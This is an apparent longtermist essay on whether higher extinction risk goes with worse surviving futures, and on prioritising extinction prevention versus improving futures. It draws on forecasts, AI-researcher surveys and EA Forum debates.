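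|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, natural or engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

For pandemics, a lasting loss of less than 1% would be enough, and it seems quite possible that a billion deaths would do that much harm to democracy and trust. For AI, the loss would have to be about 20%, so extinction remains the main long-run concern unless the catastrophe leads to something like a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks the effects of any catastrophe short of extinction eventually fade would put all these losses near zero.

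The comparison also favours methods that stop a disaster early. Lamps and vaccines can prevent both small and large pandemics, whereas a shelter prevents only extinction. If catastrophes short of extinction do lasting harm, a shelter leaves most of the total harm unprevented.

Some people reply that a catastrophe could be a "warning shot" that makes society take the danger seriously. MacAskill thinks this effect is real but limited. The world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before COVID-19, let alone for one that could kill everyone. In some ways it is worse off, because pandemics have become a political issue and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

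COVID-19 is only one case, and people might have learned a clearer lesson from a deadlier disease. But the forecasts limit how much a warning could be worth. If the risk of extinction from pandemics is 0.012% this century, a warning that eliminated all of it would raise the expected value of the future by only about 0.012%. That gain couldn't offset a lasting loss of even 0.1%, unless the warning also reduced other dangers or risks in later centuries. The reply is much stronger for someone who thinks the risk is 10%. Even then, people are probably most likely to learn from a warning in well-run worlds, where they need it least.

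### Whether anyone has measured the link

Nobody can observe a sample of worlds to check whether the more dangerous ones had worse futures. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that any event that could kill everyone has been either very improbable historically or unprecedented. The nearest substitute is to ask many people about both extinction and the quality of the future, and to see whether those who think extinction is more likely also expect a worse future.

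The 2022 tournament doesn't settle this. Its main published results give one figure per question for the whole group, so they can't show whether the people who gave a high answer to one question also gave a high answer to the other.

The best data come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). Roughly 2,700 people divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects of very advanced AI, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. About 64% gave a non-zero probability to both extremes. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

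In the whole sample, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. It follows that about 78% of the people who were not net optimists did so, compared with 48% of the optimists. An extremely bad outcome counts as a bad outcome, so anyone who gives it a high probability is less likely to count as an optimist, whatever they expect survivors to achieve. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that people who fear extinction also expect a worse future if humanity survives.

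Requiring survey answers to add up to 100% can also make people's views on extinction seem linked to their views on what happens if humanity survives, even when they are not. Suppose that one researcher gives extinction 10% and other bad outcomes 18%, while another gives them 50% and 10%. Both think that the chance of a bad outcome is 20% if humanity survives, although the second gives other bad outcomes a lower probability overall. Anyone analysing the survey would have to divide each person's answers for the other outcomes by their probability of avoiding extinction before comparing them. They would also have to separate extinction from other extremely bad outcomes, some of which could be worse.

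An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, from 2019, gives weak evidence of a positive correlation between optimism about extinction and optimism about other outcomes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 11% of respondents assigned zero probability to any neutral, bad or extremely bad outcome. General optimism about AI could also explain these answers, and the paper suggests that these respondents were overconfident.

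No one appears to have published the correlation between the probability people assign to extinction and how good they expect the future to be if humanity survives. Existing data should allow a closer estimate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey explains that each researcher who completed it answered one of several questions about extinction and the question about extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts has released open-source code for a reanalysis. The extinction question would help to distinguish extinction from other disasters, although it also covers permanent loss of human control.

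Even the right correlation would be only a proxy, because the link concerns possible worlds and a survey compares people. Each forecaster's probability of extinction is already an average over the worlds that the forecaster considers possible. For somebody who gives equal weight to all the forecasters, the covariance between risk and value has two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within each forecaster's beliefs + covariance between different forecasters' averages

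A survey that collects only averages can be used to estimate only the last term. If everyone believed MacAskill and Trammell's two-state example, they would all report a 20% risk and average Flourishing of 10%. Their answers would show no disagreement and therefore no correlation, even though everyone believed in a perfect link. Conversely, a pessimist might give worse answers than an optimist to every question even if neither thought that danger and bad futures go together. Their disagreement would count as a link only for someone unsure which of them was right about the world, and it would not be evidence about the world if they differed only in temperament.

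How much estimates of extinction risk differ suggests how much a link between that risk and the value of the future could matter. Grace and colleagues report that estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years had an average of 14.4% and a standard deviation of 22.2 percentage points. If each answer described an equally likely world, and prevention cut the risk by the same proportion in every world, the worlds it saved would have had an average risk of about 49%. With the same spread in the value of the future as in the two-state example, a correlation of −0.3 between risk and value would reduce the value of prevention by a factor of 1.7, and a correlation of −0.1 would reduce it by a factor of 1.2.

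Some of that spread is probably noise. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Random errors increase the spread and weaken the correlation, but they don't change the covariance on average if the errors in the two answers are unrelated. The covariance would therefore be more useful to publish.

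An even better survey would ask each forecaster how good they expect the future to be if humanity survives, and then how their answer would change if they learned that only one particular safety programme had prevented an AI takeover. The difference would measure how strongly each person links extinction risk to the quality of the future, which existing surveys miss. Asking the same question about an asteroid and a nuclear war would also test whether people see the hazards as differently as the argument implies they should.

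## Whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures that survive it

Even if preventing extinction is worth less than it seems, it could still be the best thing to do. That depends on the alternatives. The main one is to make the future better if humanity survives, for instance by agreeing who may own resources in space or by making it harder to seize power with the help of AI.

### How much there is to gain

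In MacAskill and Trammell's model, the value of the future is roughly the probability that we survive (S) times the value of the future if we do (F), where F is a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. The gain from raising one factor therefore depends on the size of the other. If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future, while raising F by one point adds 0.8%, 8 times as much.

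A point of S may be easier or harder to gain than a point of F, so MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal fractions of the two problems. S is 20 points short of its maximum and F is 90 points short. Removing 1% of the shortfall gains 0.02% of the best feasible value for S and 0.72% for F, which is 36 times as much. The ratio is the same for complete solutions, since eliminating all the risk of existential catastrophe would gain 2% and guaranteeing the best feasible future if humanity survives would gain 72%. MacAskill points out that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the risk.

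In general, the ratio is the odds of surviving divided by the "odds" of flourishing:

scale of improvement ÷ scale of prevention = [S ÷ (1 − S)] ÷ [F ÷ (1 − F)]

The result is therefore very sensitive to the estimates of S and F. MacAskill and Trammell consider any value reasonable from 1.9 (S = 65%, F = 50%) to 9,801 (S = 99%, F = 1%), and settle on about 100.

People disagree enormously about S. In Tremlett's symposium, Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, put the chance that all Earth-originating intelligent life dies out this century at well under 1%, partly because surviving AI systems would count as intelligent life. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the chance that a misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere at about 90% unless there is a global moratorium. If F is 10% and no other catastrophe threatens survival, improvement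 would have about 900 times the scale of prevention when the risk is 1%, and the same scale when the risk is 90%.

*The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) uses a model with fewer kinds of future. In it, humanity has a 10% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, it has a 10% chance of a near-best future and otherwise gets one worth 1% as much. Bentham's Bulldog calculates that the extinction risk does as much harm as lowering the chance of a near-best future by 1.9 percentage points. The assumptions actually give about 1.2 points, which strengthens the case for improving futures. If the worlds saved by preventing extinction had only a 2% chance of a near-best future, the figure would fall to about 0.3 points.

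### How much attention and effort each would take

A large problem can still be a bad one to work on if many people already work on it or if nobody can do much about it. MacAskill and Trammell guess that improving the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as prevention and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so that the two factors roughly cancel out.

They expect the neglect to continue mainly because most people want very much to stay alive, while there is no similar demand for, say, making good use of distant stars. The US government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, removing a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country is worth over $1 trillion to Americans.

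In Tremlett's symposium, Tremlett and one other participant doubted that a figure meant for ordinary safety decisions could be extended this far. They are probably right about the trillion dollars, but the argument depends only on a large difference in how much people care.

The same difference makes prevention easier. People who already want to survive need only be convinced that the danger is real, whereas people who don't care about the distant future have to be persuaded to care about it. Some of them may also lose from efforts to improve it, for example if AI systems gain rights that are inconvenient for their owners. Improvement may also take too long. The field of AI safety took years to build, and MacAskill and Trammell think new work on improving the future looks more promising if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

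However, they observe that tractability usually varies less than scale. If progress depends on the logarithm of the resources spent, a problem ten times less tractable than usual would need about a thousand times the resources for 10% progress, and few problems are that hard. They were very sceptical about early work on AI takeover, when there were hardly any organisations to fund or join. Now there are dozens. This is encouraging, but the example may be unrepresentative, because people are more likely to remember the fields that grew.

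Whether the link changes the choice depends on which of these estimates one accepts. If improvement has 100 times the scale of prevention and is 10 times as neglected, but is 100 times less tractable, it is 10 times as promising. If it is instead 100 times as neglected and 10 times less tractable, it is 1,000 times as promising. In both cases, a discount on prevention only widens improvement's lead. The link could change the answer under the lowest estimate of improvement's scale, 1.9 times that of prevention. If improvement is also 10 times as neglected and 100 times less tractable, prevention is about five times as promising, and a fivefold discount would make the two roughly equal.

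### Why the link counts mostly against prevention

In the two-state example, saved worlds have an average Flourishing of 1.9% instead of 10%, so eliminating all the risk gains 0.38% of the best feasible value instead of 2%. Guaranteeing the best feasible future to every surviving world gains 70.4% instead of 72%, because slightly more of the room for improvement is in worlds that might die out. This makes the gain from improving surviving worlds 185 times the gain from prevention, up from 36 times, almost entirely because prevention gains less.

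This is because the risk of catastrophe differs nineteenfold between the two states (2% and 38%), while the chance of survival differs by a factor of only 1.6 (98% and 62%). An improvement is wasted only if humanity later destroys itself, and even badly run worlds usually survive.

To test MacAskill and Trammell's view that improvement faces no matching discount, suppose that an effort raises S or F by one percentage point on average, but works better in some worlds than in others:

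| Where the effort works | Gain from a point of S | Gain from a point of F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run state only | 0.19% | 0.98% | 5 |
| Equally in both | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 |
| Removes the same fraction of the shortfall in both | 0.019% | 0.78% | 41 |
| Badly-run state only | 0.01% | 0.62% | 62 |

The value of improving the future can therefore need a matching discount, but here the discount is never more than about 22%. If an effort works best in well-run worlds, its value instead increases by the same amount.

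Improvement also gets a bonus under Forethought's model of effort, in which a unit of work multiplies the odds of success by the same amount everywhere. Effort then has the most effect on outcomes that could go either way and little effect on nearly certain ones. If we treat F as the chance of a best feasible future, that chance is 19% in the well-run state and 1% in the badly-run state, so improvement achieves about sixteen times as much in the well-run state. Well-run worlds are also more likely to survive, so the link makes improvement worth 20% more. Prevention achieves twelve times as much in the badly-run state, so the link discounts it by a factor of 4.2, slightly less than under a proportional reduction.

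Continuing danger does little to shift the comparison towards improving the future. If the same risks recurred in each of the next ten centuries and only what came after them mattered, a proportional reduction in this century's risk would lose a further 59% of its value, while an equal improvement in both states would lose 50%, because a better future is also worthless if humanity dies out before reaching it.

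The asymmetry depends on survival being likely. If the risks were 62% in the well-run state and 98% in the badly-run one, the chance of survival would differ between them by a factor of 19, and the risk by a factor of only 1.6. Worlds saved by a proportional reduction in risk would have average Flourishing of 8%, so prevention would lose only a fifth of its value. Efforts to improve badly-run worlds would almost always be wasted, because only 2% of those worlds would survive. The claim that the link favours improvement is therefore much less convincing to someone who thinks extinction is probable.

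### Whether flourishing is already decided

Uncertainty about how hard it is to flourish instead counts against trying to improve the futures that survive. Forethought compares two campaigns for a bill that seems to have an even chance of passing in a city council. In one, the councillors are undecided. In the other, the mayor has already decided how the councillors will vote, but the campaigners don't know which way. Lobbying is more useful when the councillors are undecided.

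If p is the true chance of success, the model makes the effect of a little extra effort proportional to p(1 − p). Averaging over what we believe about p gives

expected effect ∝ average p × (1 − average p) − variance of p

For a council with a known 50% chance of passing the bill, this comes to 0.25. If the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the figure is 0.09, so lobbying achieves 64% less even though the average chance is still 50%.

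Forethought estimates that uncertainty of this kind reduces the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. It also reduces the expected effect of work on survival, but by less, because we know more about survival. Nuclear near-misses, for example, suggest that survival was never guaranteed. Forethought concludes that this uncertainty should roughly double how good work on survival looks relative to work on flourishing.

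If the link between extinction risk and a worse future is weak, a twofold adjustment in favour of prevention would more than outweigh it. With a correlation of −0.3, the link reduced the value of prevention by a factor of only 1.3. With the perfect correlation in the two-state example, the reduction is a factor of about five, which is larger than the adjustment. Forethought cautions that even a twofold change is small when people are so uncertain, and advises paying most attention to how promising each particular project is. That seems sensible, since projects of the same general kind can easily differ by more than a factor of two.

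### When survival is unlikely

Even if extinction is very likely, improvement could have greater scale than prevention, provided that most surviving futures fall very far short of the best. With S at 1% and F at 0.1%, the scale of improvement is ten times that of prevention. But the surviving worlds may be very hard to improve. Humanity survives in them only because something unexpected happened, such as an AI-assisted coup, terrorist attacks that halted work in data centres, or a collapse that destroyed most human knowledge. Earlier economic trends and political habits may be little help in predicting what follows such an event.

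Survival can also be evidence about moral questions. Suppose that someone gives a 30% chance to the idea that human minds are special, and that their other beliefs depend on it:

| | If human minds are special | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that animals have as much moral weight as humans | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that nobody can build machines as smart as humans | 50% | 10% |

If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving where such machines are impossible and a 1% chance where they are possible, its overall chance is about 21%. This person starts with 59% confidence that animals have as much moral weight as humans, but the figure falls to 34% in worlds that survive unaided, because survival suggests that human minds are special. Someone planning to improve those worlds should therefore give animals less weight than they otherwise would.

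The inference is reversed for work on preventing extinction. In the worlds where humanity would have died out, the same beliefs imply a 66% chance that animals have full moral weight, because nearly all of those worlds contain the dangerous machines. So two people with identical beliefs should use different moral assumptions if one works on preventing extinction and the other works on improving futures in which humanity would survive anyway.

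Surviving worlds may also differ more from one another when survival is unlikely. In a simple model, each possible world is a point on a map, with similar worlds close together and the likeliest worlds near the centre. Markers labelled "extinction" or "survival" are scattered over the map, and each world has the fate of its nearest marker. If extinction covers most of the centre, the surviving worlds are in scattered regions that may be far apart.

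That makes it harder to find improvements that help in all of them. For example, suppose that ordinary governments would let AI cause extinction. Humanity might survive because governments were unusually reckless and started a nuclear war that stopped AI development, or because they were unusually careful and acted on early warnings. Moving power from AI companies to governments would probably make the future worse in the reckless case and better in the careful one. The event that saved humanity might also undo any improvements people had made to laws or institutions beforehand.

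These are good reasons to think that improvement becomes less tractable as the risk rises, but only if there are many different ways to survive. If the only realistic way were an international halt to AI development, the surviving worlds would resemble each other, and people could plan for what should happen during the halt. The surviving worlds could also be quite ordinary if survival depended on luck, as in the earlier example of a single AI training run.

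Even for a pessimist, the difficulties need not decide which to prioritize. With the risks of 62% and 98% above, solving the problem of flourishing would gain about 2.6 times as much as eliminating the risk, so prevention is the better choice only if it is more than 2.6 times as tractable, after allowing for neglect. It seems quite likely to be that much more tractable if nobody can predict what sort of world would survive.

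### Where the public debates touched on the link

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, has held two public discussions of this choice on its website, the EA Forum. In one, *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), participants debated whether additional work should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. Most of the arguments concerned tractability, population ethics and suffering, but a few were relevant to whether a higher risk of extinction tends to go with a worse future if we survive.

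One voter in the *Discussion Thread* suggested that any large reduction in risk would take a lot of coordination, which would probably make the surviving worlds better too. The voter thought it at least as likely that some of those worlds would exploit most of their inhabitants without regard to their suffering. Both could happen, since people can coordinate well for their own benefit while ignoring animals or digital minds.

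Another voter had come to think that aligning AI is easy but governing it is hard. Extinction from AI would then be unlikely, but a government or corporation could use obedient AI systems to make a bad society permanent. Worlds like this have a low extinction risk but a bad future, which weakens the link between high risk and a worse future. Suppose we add a third, equally likely state to the two-state example, with the low risk of the well-run state and the low Flourishing of the badly-run one. The discount on a proportional reduction then falls from 5.3 to 3.8.

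Competition could further weaken the link between a high risk of extinction and a worse long-run future. Rivalry between scientists, companies and countries has brought much of humanity's progress, but it also drives the race to build dangerous AI. A world under a single power might therefore be safer but worse. However, competition may become less useful. Societies that encouraged discovery and trade have tended to do best, but that advantage could disappear once AI has made most of the discoveries.

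Even if competition makes dangerous worlds better in some ways, we have another reason to expect saved worlds to be badly run. An effort makes a difference only if nobody else would have done the same thing. Suppose well-run worlds would build an asteroid defence without our help 80% of the time, and badly-run worlds only 20% of the time. Asteroids threaten both equally, but four-fifths of the worlds our defence saves would be badly run, and average Flourishing across all saved worlds would be 4.6%. The more a project does what a competent society would have done anyway, the more we should expect the worlds it saves to be badly run, whatever the hazard.

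Neglect has the same effect on efforts to improve the future, but the loss is much smaller. If four-fifths of the worlds where our efforts made a difference were badly run, the average chance of survival in those worlds would be 69% instead of 80%.

Other voters wanted to work on survival first and improve the future later. One argued for this order because new technologies are most likely to cause extinction soon after their invention. The main difficulty, which this voter acknowledged, is that humanity's values might also become fixed when superintelligent AI arrives. If so, it may be too late to improve the future afterward. The argument works better for engineered pandemics, which threaten survival without giving anyone lasting control.

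jackva objected to holding the debate at all, because few projects differ predictably in whether they help survival or flourishing, and because talk of trading extinction against other concerns alienates people. The practical objection is a strong one for broad policies such as protecting democracy. It is weaker for far-UVC lamps or rules about distant stars, which clearly do more for one factor than the other.

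The *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, from the 2026 discussion, hardly mentions the link but considers a policy that might help both factors. One participant argued for pausing AI development immediately, to gain time for moral questions as well as safety. Another estimated that a pause could be ten times as useful once AI is capable enough to help answer those questions, and favoured an international pause in two years over one now, while partly conceding that waiting risks missing the chance to pause. An international pause also requires rival countries to cooperate, so a world in which one prevents extinction is probably better than average.

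### Practical options

Anyone who accepts the link could favour work on hazards that have little to do with social disorder. On the earlier rough figures, a world saved from an asteroid or supervolcano is worth about 3.5 times as much as one saved from deliberate nuclear war. But the superforecasters put the extinction risk from nuclear war about seventeen times higher than the risk from natural disasters other than disease, so eliminating the nuclear risk would still gain about five times as much as eliminating the natural one. The difference in value justifies choosing the natural hazard only if reducing its risk by a given amount costs less than 3.5 times as much as reducing the nuclear risk by the same amount. As in the asteroid example, the advantage may be smaller if well-run worlds would have protected themselves.

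A more promising option is to choose methods of prevention that also improve the future. With S at 80% and F at 10%, and no link, it is worth giving up a percentage point of survival for an extra eighth of a point of flourishing. With the link in the two-state example and a proportional reduction in risk, about a fortieth of a point is enough. Someone comparing two ways to prevent an AI takeover could therefore prefer the slightly less effective one if it also made a permanent dictatorship less likely. Protecting checks on government power, or developing AI that helps rivals negotiate, might reduce the risk of extinction and also improve the future. The same arithmetic makes harmful side effects more serious. If a method prevents extinction by concentrating power, a little damage to flourishing is enough to cancel its benefit.

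People can also work on prevention for the sake of those now alive. MacAskill notes that special obligations to the present generation generally favour work on survival. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about eight million lives in expectation, regardless of any discount on the long-run future. If half of someone's case for prevention rested on these lives and half on the long-run future, a fivefold discount on the second half would leave 60% of the original case.

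Concern for the present can also support some work on improvement. In the 2026 discussion, Moorhouse said that considerations about the distant future rarely determine which topics Forethought prioritises, because those topics could matter enormously within our own lifetimes. For instance, preventing an AI-assisted coup would protect people from living under a dictator, even if the dictatorship would not have lasted into the distant future.
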